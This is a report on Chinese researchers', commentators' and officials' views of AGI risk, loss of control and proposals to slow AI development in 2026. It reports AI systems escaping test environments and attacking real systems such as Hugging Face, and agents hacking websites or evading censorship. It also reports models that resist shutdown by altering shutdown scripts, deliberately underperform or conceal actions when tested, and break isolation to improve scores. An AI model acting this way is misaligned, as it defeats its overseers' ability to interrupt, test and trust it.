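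On 16 September, DoNews carried a much more argumentative column, *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*. The columnist, She Zongming, compares superintelligence to a martial-arts manual in a famous Chinese novel, which gives its readers great power and can drive them mad. In the novel, a respected master wins the manual and locks it away. The columnist thinks Amodei lacks the standing to do the same, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and would benefit most if everyone else slowed down. Unlike Synced, which had blurred the point, the columnist says openly that Amodei limits the first round of coordination to democracies and supports chip controls on China, yet needs China's help to slow AI worldwide.

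The column's complaint about China is serious, because a country has little reason to join a slowdown that its rival intends to use to stay ahead. Its dismissal of a pause as a delusion is weaker, since Amodei had not asked for one. The suspicion it raises that Anthropic wants regulation to shut out competitors also needs qualifying because, as Lawfare points out, Amodei repeatedly asked in his January essay for lighter rules for small companies not working at the frontier. Those lighter rules would not help DeepSeek or Moonshot, which work at the frontier.

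Much of the scepticism in the DoNews column comes from Western sources. It quotes the American investor Marc Andreessen, who called the essay a pitch to sell shares in the form of a paper, and cites two other American investors who accuse Anthropic of wanting to capture its regulators. AI Era's article on *AI 2027* had also ended with American critics who found the scenario unscientific. Chinese readers who follow the Western debate therefore get arguments against slowing down along with the warnings.

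Some Chinese academics were suspicious of Anthropic as well. A research centre at Fudan University asked what commercial interests and political considerations lay behind an essay on AI policy that Amodei had published in June. In another article, the centre described Anthropic's emphasis on safety limits as a "carefully constructed protective layer" around its work for the American military.

Three articles are too few to show that opinion in China had turned, and Zhihu users had already doubted the motives behind *AI 2027* in April 2025. The Global Times attacked Amodei, but She accepts most of his argument about the danger. In the column, She argues that a call for a pause was premature in 2023 and that ignoring the risk is no longer defensible now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The column is particularly favorable to Amodei's proposal to place outside inspectors permanently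 inside AI companies.

She also describes hearing Huang Tiejun, who signed the 2023 pause letter, speak at a recent Peking University seminar. Huang reportedly said that people needn't worry about AI exterminating them, because they would be to AI what apes are to humans, and humans don't think of exterminating apes. The columnist was not reassured, because apes don't compete with humans for much, whereas eight billion people occupy most of the resources an AI might want.

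## What lab researchers told visitors in spring 2026

The most direct evidence of how Chinese researchers who train large models think about AGI risk comes from a trip in late April and early May 2026. A group of American and British writers and AI specialists spent about nine days visiting Chinese labs and met researchers from most of the leading companies. The researchers talked a great deal about chips, data and coding tools, but very little about catastrophic risks.

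Four of the travellers wrote about this at some length. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American research institute Ai2, wrote *Notes from inside China's AI labs* for Interconnects. Kevin Xu wrote his account for Interconnected. Matt White, a technology chief at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, wrote *Eight Days in China*. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* is by the writer behind China Chatbot, a newsletter on Chinese AI. The writers Afra Wang, Jasmine Sun and Kai Williams also went.

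| Traveller | What researchers said about long-term risk | Traveller's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Few had developed opinions or wanted to influence the outcome | They grew up in a system that does not encourage such debate |
| Xu | Few thought much about the effects on society | The state decides such matters, so they see no point in spending time on them |
| White | Talk of existential risk was largely absent | Different institutional priorities and regulations, and perhaps a preference for problems that have already appeared |
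| China Chatbot author | Several said they concentrated on the practical safety of current models | Commercial pressure to release products |

### Who was in the room

Xu estimates that the group talked to about 85 per cent of the leading labs. His list includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance's Seed, and the AI teams of the phone maker Xiaomi and the payments company Ant Group. None of the travellers' lists includes Tencent or the state-backed labs, so the visitors probably missed many of the Chinese researchers whose main job is to test models for dangerous capabilities.

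Many of the people the visitors met were doctoral students. Xu describes "interns" who stay for a year or two and have the same access to data and computing power as permanent staff. Lambert found that students made up a large proportion of the core contributors at all the labs. These students know how the models are trained, but they are unlikely to know what their chief executive would do if a model failed a safety test.

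Some meetings took place in large conference rooms, where Xu felt like a foreign dignitary, and others over pizza or in hotel lobbies. The China Chatbot author thought the conference rooms were unsuitable for sensitive questions. Xu says the visitors chose not to press their hosts about smuggled chips because they didn't want to be bad guests.

The hosts had something to gain from a good impression. The Beijing News quoted an unnamed person who had met the visitors and thought Chinese labs had more practical experience than their guests. This person called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas, and hoped companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt them. The technicians seem to have simply wanted to swap technical knowledge with Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand.

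The four accounts are not independent, because the travellers sat in many of the same meetings and compared notes afterwards. Afra Wang commented on a draft of the China Chatbot piece, and Xu helped its author recall an important conversation. Xu also combines what he heard in private conversations without naming the labs, so readers can't tell how many people held a particular view.

### "When the AI can replace me"

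When Xu's group asked researchers how they defined AGI, more than a few, at different labs, gave exactly the same answer: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" A technician at Moonshot told the China Chatbot author much the same. According to Xu, the researchers said it cheerfully. They were curious whether people could build a machine more capable than its maker, and expected to find something else to do if that happened.

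Others joked about AGI. A Moonshot researcher said, half seriously, that AGI was the friends you make along the way. Visitors to Z.ai's showroom could read on a screen that the company's journey to AGI was 42 per cent complete and always would be. The number is a reference to the comic science-fiction novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

A model that met the researchers' definition could replace them at building AI, so it could do most of the work of designing its own successor. Many Western writers worry most about this step, which is also the fourth rung on Liang Wenfeng's ladder. The definition sounds modest because it covers one job instead of most intellectual work. None of the travellers reports a researcher who drew this conclusion from it.

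White's account seems to conflict with Xu's. White says that in eight days of conversations, nobody described their work on agents as building tools to replace colleagues. The two may have been asking about different things, since White was discussing existing products and Xu a hypothetical machine. Some researchers had thought about losing work to AI. The Moonshot technician was more worried about the job market than about existential risk. Lambert met a researcher who had considered becoming a professor but joked that language models had solved education, so no student would want to talk to him.

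### Whose job it is to worry

When Lambert asked researchers about the long-term social risks of AI, they were often simply confused. He came to think they saw the question as a "category error", because their role was to build the best model. One of them cited the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China while lawyers run the United States.

Xu heard a similar answer about safety. Everyone agreed that AI should not do bad things, and thought the government should and could make sure of it. This attitude limits what Western writing can achieve. An essay may persuade a researcher that superintelligence is dangerous, but if he thinks the danger is the government's business, he has no reason to work differently. The same attitude could also make a slowdown easier if Beijing ordered one, since researchers who leave such decisions to the state would probably not campaign against it.

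The technicians at Moonshot were the most dismissive. They called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models, because the company had so little computing power. This may be a fair estimate of Moonshot's prospects, but it is a poor argument against safety research, much of which is about existing models. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of its test environment, though it was nowhere near superintelligent. The technicians probably meant what they said, since they were talking to foreigners whom their company wanted to impress and could easily have professed concern.

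White found that most major Chinese labs do have safety researchers on staff, and calls their work genuine. It centres on moderating content, complying with regulations and preventing misuse.

After the visit, the China Chatbot author wondered how well senior academics such as Andrew Yao and Gao Wen represent the companies when they talk about AGI. The four accounts suggest that the academics don't represent them well, since none mentions Yao's worry about models that deceive their makers. The signatures he and his colleagues collected are therefore a poor guide to opinion among the people who train China's commercial models.

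### Agents that hack websites

Researchers had more to say about controlling AI when they faced the problem at work. A developer who trained agents for a Chinese company told the China Chatbot author that the main difficulty was preventing the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own safety framework and also drawn on the work of METR, the American evaluation group. The China Chatbot author had run into a similar problem when a version of the agent OpenClaw, which Tencent had built into WeChat, tried to get past China's internet censorship to find information.

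The developer's remark is unusual evidence of adoption because it comes from someone who builds models for a company. But the evidence is weak, since it concerns one unnamed developer at one unnamed company and only one of the travellers reports it. We don't know whether the team took a particular test from METR or just a general approach, or whether the framework ever delayed a release.

In Sheehan's account of Chinese regulation, foreign ideas pass through scholars and officials and reach companies as rules. In this case, an engineer with an immediate problem apparently went straight to an American source. The technicians had already been working on agent safety for months by the time of the trip, and the CAC, the internet regulator, issued its opinions on agents only after the trip. A Western group may therefore influence a Chinese lab more easily by publishing a useful test than a frightening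 essay.

None of this was slowing the companies down. Competition was pushing them to release agents as quickly as possible. In one conversation, the China Chatbot author heard that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off approach for now so that the industry could develop. Companies seemed to assume that they should do as much as they could before the regulator intervened. If so, the prospect of stricter rules gives them a reason to hurry.

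### Worried experts and a former ByteDance engineer

In June 2026 the American magazine WIRED gave a very different impression of Chinese opinion, after its reporter Will Knight attended BAAI's annual conference in Beijing. According to the summary in Bai (2026), *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA*, his article shows that Chinese and American researchers both fear an AI "Chernobyl moment", a disaster that would permanently destroy public trust in the technology.

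The phrase came from an American, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who spoke by video link. The Chinese expert Knight quotes by name is Lin Yun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works on cybersecurity. Lin expects AI to help hackers more than defenders at first, but defenders more in the long run. He wants countries to share what they know about the risks when they can do so without revealing sensitive details. A Greek translation of the article mentions sessions on recursive self-improvement. But Spider's Web's *Świat czeka na katastrofę AI* (2026) reports that participants considered criminal misuse of AI much more likely than an AI revolt.

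In these reports, an unnamed person from a leading Chinese AI company said that security concerns were one reason the most advanced Chinese models were no longer open. The travellers had heard commercial reasons for this. Some labs told Xu that releasing a model with a trillion or more parameters was a waste because nobody could run it on their own machine, and that they would rather sell access to it. White found that labs were charging for access to their most capable systems to pay for the chips. Both motives may be real, but a lab that closes a model for profit gives up nothing for safety and can keep building at the same speed.

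WIRED's report contradicts the travellers' accounts less than it seems to. The worried experts in the report were mostly academics, and they were mostly worried about cyberattacks. The travellers asked company staff about AGI and society.

Zhang Chi spent a year on the mathematics team at ByteDance's Seed before moving to Peking University. He described that year in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, a podcast interview from spring 2026. He could speak more freely than the researchers the visitors met, because he had left and was using his own name. He says he quit because he found preparing data for models boring and wanted to do research. He doesn't mention any worry about where the work was leading.

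Zhang's team leaders cared mainly about scores on the benchmarks they were responsible for. They wanted to beat the American models, but it was acceptable to "just catch up". Zhang says ByteDance could complete a full round of training about every six months, while Google was rumoured to need only three months. He thinks the gap with American labs is growing. He also thinks the students and colleagues around him would agree, but the heads of companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax would not.

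Zhang was asked how widely ByteDance's leaders believed that scaling up language models would lead to AGI, but he answered only for himself. He doesn't think it will, although he expects the models to be very useful. Catastrophic risk didn't come up, so the interview is little evidence of whether ByteDance's staff are worried about it. But the interview helps explain why AGI risk might seem remote to someone in Zhang's old job who doubted that scaling would ever produce AGI and could see that the company was behind.

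### Why they say so little

The researchers almost certainly know about the warnings. When White asked how they kept up with American labs, he found that every researcher he spoke to read X every day, although China blocks it. Western researchers often argue about the dangers of AI there. The Chinese researchers may skip the posts about superintelligence, but they can find them without relying on WeChat summaries. Many Chinese researchers also use Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and some judge new models by Western evaluators' ratings.

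A lack of interest is more plausible. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, told The New York Times that the industry often ignores these discussions because it thinks AI is at a very early stage, according to a summary by Minval Politika. In the same article, Liang Fang of Concordia AI suggested a cultural reason, that Chinese tradition regards technology as part of nature and so more as a companion than a destroyer. That may influence how people talk, but the idea of an AI catastrophe can't be very foreign in China, since most respondents to Zeng Yi's 2021 survey saw an existential risk in strong AI.

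Youth can explain only part of why the researchers rarely discuss catastrophe. White puts the average age of those he met at about 25, and one lab told him it had high-school students on its team. Young people given a powerful computer and a hard problem may well prefer working on the problem to discussing philosophy. But the companies' founders, who are older and have far more say over strategy, rarely discuss catastrophe in public either.

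The Moonshot technicians said they put off dealing with problems because they were short of chips. That can't be the whole story, because China Chatbot found the same habit at every lab on the trip, including those with plenty of computing power. A better, broader explanation is that people have little reason to spend time on a danger they believe is far off, or that they expect an American lab to meet first. Zhang doubts that current methods lead to AGI, Cai says the industry thinks it is early days, and the Moonshot technicians thought superintelligence was beyond their means. If this explanation is right, attitudes could change quickly once a Chinese lab takes the lead.

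Xu's preferred explanation for the silence is a division of roles. American researchers who worry about AI can lobby politicians or start a public argument, but rank-and-file researchers in China have no comparable way to act on their views, so forming them seems a waste of energy. This fits what researchers told him about the government's responsibility for safety. It fits the agent developers less well, because they wrote their own safety framework without waiting for the CAC. The division seems to apply to questions about society, but not to a model misbehaving on someone's own computer.

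Limits on speech are the hardest explanation to test. In his published notes, Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss jobs, ethics and the future to "extreme humility", and wrote that they didn't want to comment on issues they weren't informed about. On 7 May he replaced this passage, explaining that humility could still play a part, but that the habit also came from the system in which the researchers had been raised and trained, and in which they had succeeded. He doesn't quote any researcher who gave either reason, so his correction shows how easily a visitor can mistake caution for modesty, but doesn't establish which one explains the researchers' reluctance.

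In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues that the AI debate in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Censors have also removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools. Executives have had warnings too. The authorities barred those of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta. The case was in the news during the visitors' trip.

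These cases make it easy to understand why a young engineer would avoid telling foreigners how a government should handle AI. But none of the cases is about AGI risk, and Wang quotes no lab researchers. Yao and Zeng have spoken openly about existential risk for years, and Zhihu users argued freely about *AI 2027*. Some of the people the visitors met also openly doubted official claims. The government wants AI to reach 70 per cent of key areas of Chinese life and infrastructure by 2027, but one person told the China Chatbot author that the real figure was "not even at 10 percent".

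People seem to have been more careful on subjects where Beijing has a clear position, such as its support for open models. A well-known Chinese policy expert told the group that safety researchers were concerned because individuals, not just companies, could now advance frontier models. The China Chatbot author then asked whether open models worried the expert. The expert paused briefly, then said no, because they helped poorer countries develop, which is also the official line. The expert may sincerely think the benefits outweigh the risk, but the pause suggests some caution.

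An anonymous survey of lab staff would help to distinguish between these explanations. Many researchers should admit to worries in such a survey if they are keeping quiet out of fear, but few would if they have learned to leave such questions to others. None of these accounts cites such a survey. Wang's figures come from a KPMG poll of the public in 47 countries, in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Zeng's survey included some people who worked in AI, but most of today's leading Chinese start-ups did not exist when they answered it.

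The closest thing to an anonymous answer is a reader's comment under Lambert's notes on Interconnects. The reader claimed to work at one of the labs Lambert had named, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. The reader told Lambert that he had probably seen less rivalry between Chinese labs than there was, because people did not want to show it to a visitor. The reader also doubted that an engineering culture alone could build superintelligence, since that would take people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence". In practice, the reader wrote, wider concerns about society and morality are often overwhelmed by a purely technical way of thinking "and also by power". The reader didn't specify whether this meant the power of managers or of the state.

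## What the Chinese government says about speed and loss of control, 2017–2026

Lab researchers told visitors in spring 2026 that the government should and could stop AI from doing harm. Chinese officials accepted that task long ago, and since 2023 they have warned more and more often that people might lose control of AI. They have also pressed for the whole economy to adopt it quickly. No official is known to have asked a Chinese lab to build its models more slowly.

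### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speech in Shanghai

The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and called for AI development to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Xi Jinping used the same three words in 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's forum that "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, so the 2017 wording doesn't prove that anyone in government was worried about AI escaping human control.

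Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, was more specific in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that mankind needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's July 2026 memo. He also wanted AI systems tested throughout their life cycle. In the quoted remarks, he didn't say who would press the button or what would count as a critical moment. A government can also want the ability to stop without wanting to slow down before then.

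That October the Foreign Ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI summit. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Britain had chosen the summit's subject, so the declaration is better evidence of what Beijing would accept than of what it would have written itself.

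In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders made an AI safety supervision system one of their goals for the next five years. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu Province went further in the party newspaper, the People's Daily, and called for research on the safety and controllability of general-purpose large models.

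Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang probably came closest to criticising the race itself. At Davos in January 2025 he warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He proposed robust rules drawn up under the United Nations, but did not suggest that China or anyone else should build less in the meantime.

The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, discussed AI that April and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems. In July 2025 the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its opening lines describe AI as a driving force for a new industrial transformation and "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Digital Watch, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The plan also repeated the call for a widely recognised framework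 for governing safety.

In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told business leaders in Dalian that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He added that there could be serious consequences "if governance in this area fails to keep pace".

Xi made four recommendations in his speech at the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July, according to the bilingual text. The first was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" for innovation and open-source AI, and the second was to keep AI "always under human control". He ended by asking governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks, so placing it second of four gave it more prominence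 than before.

### Targets for using AI

The official targets for speed are mostly about using AI. The State Council's 2025 plan for the AI Plus initiative set the 70 per cent target for 2027 and raised it to 90 per cent for 2030. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI Plus was advancing and that the core industries of the "smart economy" were already worth more than a trillion yuan. China could meet such targets with existing models if enough factories, hospitals and offices adopted them.

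The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) also prioritizes progress at the frontiers of science and technology, including AI, according to *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026). That covers research as well as adoption, and research on frontier models could lead to AGI. But none of the speeches and plans described here gives a date for AGI or makes it a national goal, whereas Liang Wenfeng has made it DeepSeek's goal.

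The leadership still takes an interest in the labs that are trying to build AGI. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was invited to meet both Li Qiang and Xi. According to Singer and colleagues, the leadership wanted China to adopt AI rapidly and become self-sufficient in everything needed to make it. A lab working towards AGI helps with both, because its models go into products and it is a demanding customer for Chinese chipmakers. Beijing can therefore support DeepSeek's work without sharing Liang's belief that AGI will come within our lifetimes.

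### Equal emphasis, with development first

Officials use the phrase "equal emphasis on development and safety" (发展和安全并重) to reconcile speed with caution. It appears in the final 2023 rules on generative AI, which were looser than the draft. Singer and colleagues link the change to the party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The Foreign Ministry repeated the phrase in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

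The emphasis isn't quite equal. Immediately after the formula, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest official catalogue of AI risks, states that promoting innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务). It calls preventing risks the "starting point and goal" of governance. In the same passage of Xi's speech, the Chinese text gives development and safety equal weight, while the official English version says China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". An English reader would think Xi gave safety more priority than he did.

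Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. On this view, a country can have both speed and safety as long as its regulators keep up. In the Chinese text, he argues that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against loss of control. Li made the same point in Dalian. Neither man mentioned that a government could also keep regulation from falling behind by slowing the technology down.

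Their approach may work well for fraud or faulty agents, since regulators can see what went wrong and write a rule. But if Zeng Yi is right that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe, regulators would have no effective safeguards to require, however quickly they wrote rules.

Beijing's confidence makes more sense if its officials expect AI to remain an ordinary technology. Chinese policymakers have generally treated it as powerful but governable, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Lu adds that when Chinese models lagged behind, decision-makers saw the models' own safety as a distant concern and thought regulating how people used them was enough.

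### What binds developers

The 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to evaluate it for safety, mostly to prevent politically sensitive output. According to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026), models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, but the rules don't cover later changes. That is a serious gap for open-weight models, which users can retrain.

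The review also comes too late to control training. A lab can build a very capable model and, without offering it to the public, use it to help design the next one. A review before release would not cover this use, which is the one Liang cares about most.

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued AI agent guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour and recover from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

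These measures respond to real incidents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Wang therefore had a Chinese example too, although K3 is not reported to have attacked anyone.

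The AI law on the State Council's 2026 agenda is much less advanced. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, said only that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation.

No known Chinese rule limits how capable a model may become or how much computing power a lab may use to train it. Labs do not need a licence to start a training run. Lu describes the existing requirements on the underlying models as modest. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. These changes could delay products, but a lab could keep training while it waited for permission. So far, Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips have probably slowed training more than any of its safety rules.

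### Three editions of the safety framework

The government's most detailed statements about loss of control are in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a technical committee that writes many of China's AI standards, drafts it under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the framework could preview standards and perhaps rules.

| Edition | On loss of control | Other additions |
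|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | First catalogue of risks and countermeasures |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first | Wider social risks, principles for grading risks and a principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models already reportedly resist shutdown and deceive their testers | Separate sections on agents and robots |

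The 2024 edition said only that a struggle between AI and humans for control could not be ruled out. An expert commentary on the 2025 edition, which the CAC published on its website, raised the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. Research institutes and companies helped to write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new edition describes three kinds of model behaviour from industry reports. Some models continued with a task after being ordered to shut down, for instance by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make models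 harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. The deceptive models that Andrew Yao warns about pose the same problem.

The preface also mentions recursive self-improvement. TC260 sees signs that AI is beginning to accelerate its own progress and asks whether the speed and direction of development might exceed what humans can predict and control. It calls only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), whereas many Western writers want a slowdown.

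The Chinese framework lists loss of control among many other dangers, including false training data, theft of secrets and American export controls, which it treats as a risk to the supply of chips and software. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews calls the item on export controls the most striking in the document and argues that America fears technology escaping from humans, while China fears technology escaping from the order of the state and society. This contrast is too simple, because the framework covers both concerns, and its passages on shutdown and deception have little to do with political order.

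Some senior officials seem to put political order first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in September 2026 listing six risks from AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that the first was the use of deepfakes and automated accounts against China's political system. The others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of human control over AI was not one of the six. That may reflect Chen's job, since his ministry is responsible for counterespionage, but it also shows that a minister could write at length about AI risk two months after Xi's speech without listing loss of control separately.

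### A safety association without a laboratory

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023 is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It made its public debut in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. MIRI's memo wrongly dates its founding to June 2025, the month Singer and colleagues published their study of it.

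The association's members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under MIIT. The founders joined existing institutions in a network instead of creating a new agency, so the government did not have to favour one of them. The association's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. When Singer and colleagues looked, its website was only in English, and it had no visible staff or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, began with about £50 million a year.

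CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do, and it has no known power over Chinese labs. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but it is unclear which ministry backs it. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be the NDRC.

The association's English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. A document from its launch shows a similar difference. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes only early warnings about such systems, without thresholds that would give regulators a definite point at which to act.

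### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement with China to establish it shortly before the 2026 conference. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia. The United States, Britain and the European Union are not members.

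So far WAICO looks more like an organisation for sharing AI and setting standards than one for restraining AI. In his speech welcoming WAICO, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for using AI, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these promises would restrict a frontier lab, and WAICO has no known power to inspect one. It could eventually help governments agree on safety standards, but the United States, which has the strongest labs outside China, isn't taking part.

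George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Schaefer calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is better than most of China's earlier attempts of this kind but wants a broader range of countries to join.

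### Willing to coordinate, or courting developing countries?

In its memo, MIRI argues that Beijing is ready to coordinate on the dangers of AI and has consistently signalled this since at least 2017. As evidence, it quotes Xi, Li, Ding, Zhang and several scientists, and cites Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The repetition is significant because officials of several ranks have made similar offers over three years, to foreign and Chinese audiences.

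However, the officials in the memo offer to discuss rules, build institutions and improve safeguards, but none offers to slow down, let alone accept the international halt that MIRI wants. The memo quotes Xi on loss of control but leaves out his remark about a horse that runs fast and his call to seize a historic opportunity.

Several specialists in DigiChina's forum think the speeches are mainly addressed to developing countries. Johanna Costigan, an editor there, notes that policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss Beijing's language about equality and diverse civilisations, but they aren't its target audience. Countries without frontier labs have reason to welcome a promise that they won't be left out. Lu thinks Chinese leaders also have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic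 or opportunistic.

The Chinese government seems to be genuinely worried about AI systems that disobey, and to find the worry useful abroad as well. Diplomacy explains the speeches in Shanghai and Davos fairly well, but it doesn't explain why officials are drafting a compulsory standard for Chinese agents, or why Xi raised loss of control at a closed Politburo session in January 2026, during a general discussion of future technologies.

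What Xi means by control is less certain. Arcesati points to an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before Xi's speech. It suggests a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A country could lose control in this sense if people handed over too many decisions, even if no machine rebelled. Someone worried about that would probably want limits on how people use AI, but might see no need to limit training.

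### Traces of Western writing

Neither Xi nor Li credits a Western book or essay on AGI, and TC260's framework cites only "industry reports" for its examples of misbehaving models. Any link to Western writing therefore has to be inferred from wording, timing and the people involved.

The dangers listed in the 2024 framework resemble the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had proposed in Beijing six months earlier and then taken to senior officials. Both lists include AI that copies itself and AI that seeks power, but only the framework mentions self-awareness. Its drafters may have combined the red lines with the worry about machine consciousness in the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues. That paper also drew on Bostrom, so the Chinese and Western sources are hard to separate.

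The phrase "always under human control" had already appeared in China in 2021, in ethical norms from an advisory committee to the Ministry of Science and Technology. Xue Lan, who later signed several of the scientists' statements, chaired the committee. He is a plausible link between international discussions and official language, but he helped to produce this phrase two years before the dialogues began. Chinese leaders also generally favour control, so they had little need for a Western author to suggest it.

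The third edition of the framework copies almost word for word Xi's sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi's sentence in turn resembles the Politburo's wording from April 2025. The three texts repeat one official position, so they should not count as three independent signs of concern.

Western test results and accidents have had a clearer influence than Western essays. Singer and colleagues note that by mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had published reports of models that deceived people or evaded oversight. The framework's example of a model that attacks real systems to improve its test score closely matches the Hugging Face incident. The drafters, like the developer who borrowed from METR, seem to have used evidence about how agents fail.

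Western influence on institutions is easier to trace. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark raised matters that led to the idea of a Chinese safety institute, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. Eight months later, CnAISDA presented itself in Paris as China's version of a safety institute. Its launch document described the work of such institutes as evaluation, research and standard-setting, much as the British institute had described its own. The Chinese founders adopted the label and the international role but left out the central job, testing models.

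The preface's warning about recursive self-improvement is harder to trace because it isn't in Xi's speech. Western writers have discussed the idea for years, but Wu Yongming and Liang Wenfeng have also presented it as the next stage of their companies' plans. TC260 could have learned about it from Chinese companies that hope to achieve it.

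## China's answer to the American calls for a slowdown, July to December 2026

Between July and November 2026, staff and heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. Most of their proposals would apply to American companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted China to cooperate eventually and to have fewer chips in the meantime. Chinese state media attacked the whole plan. Senior scientists rejected a general slowdown, but some of them supported safety measures that Amodei had also proposed.

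### What the Americans proposed

In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's head of research and Meta AI's chief scientist, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

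OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign. He said in an interview published the same day that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. He wanted to avoid the appearance of collusion between labs or of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei made a specific proposal for slowing down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

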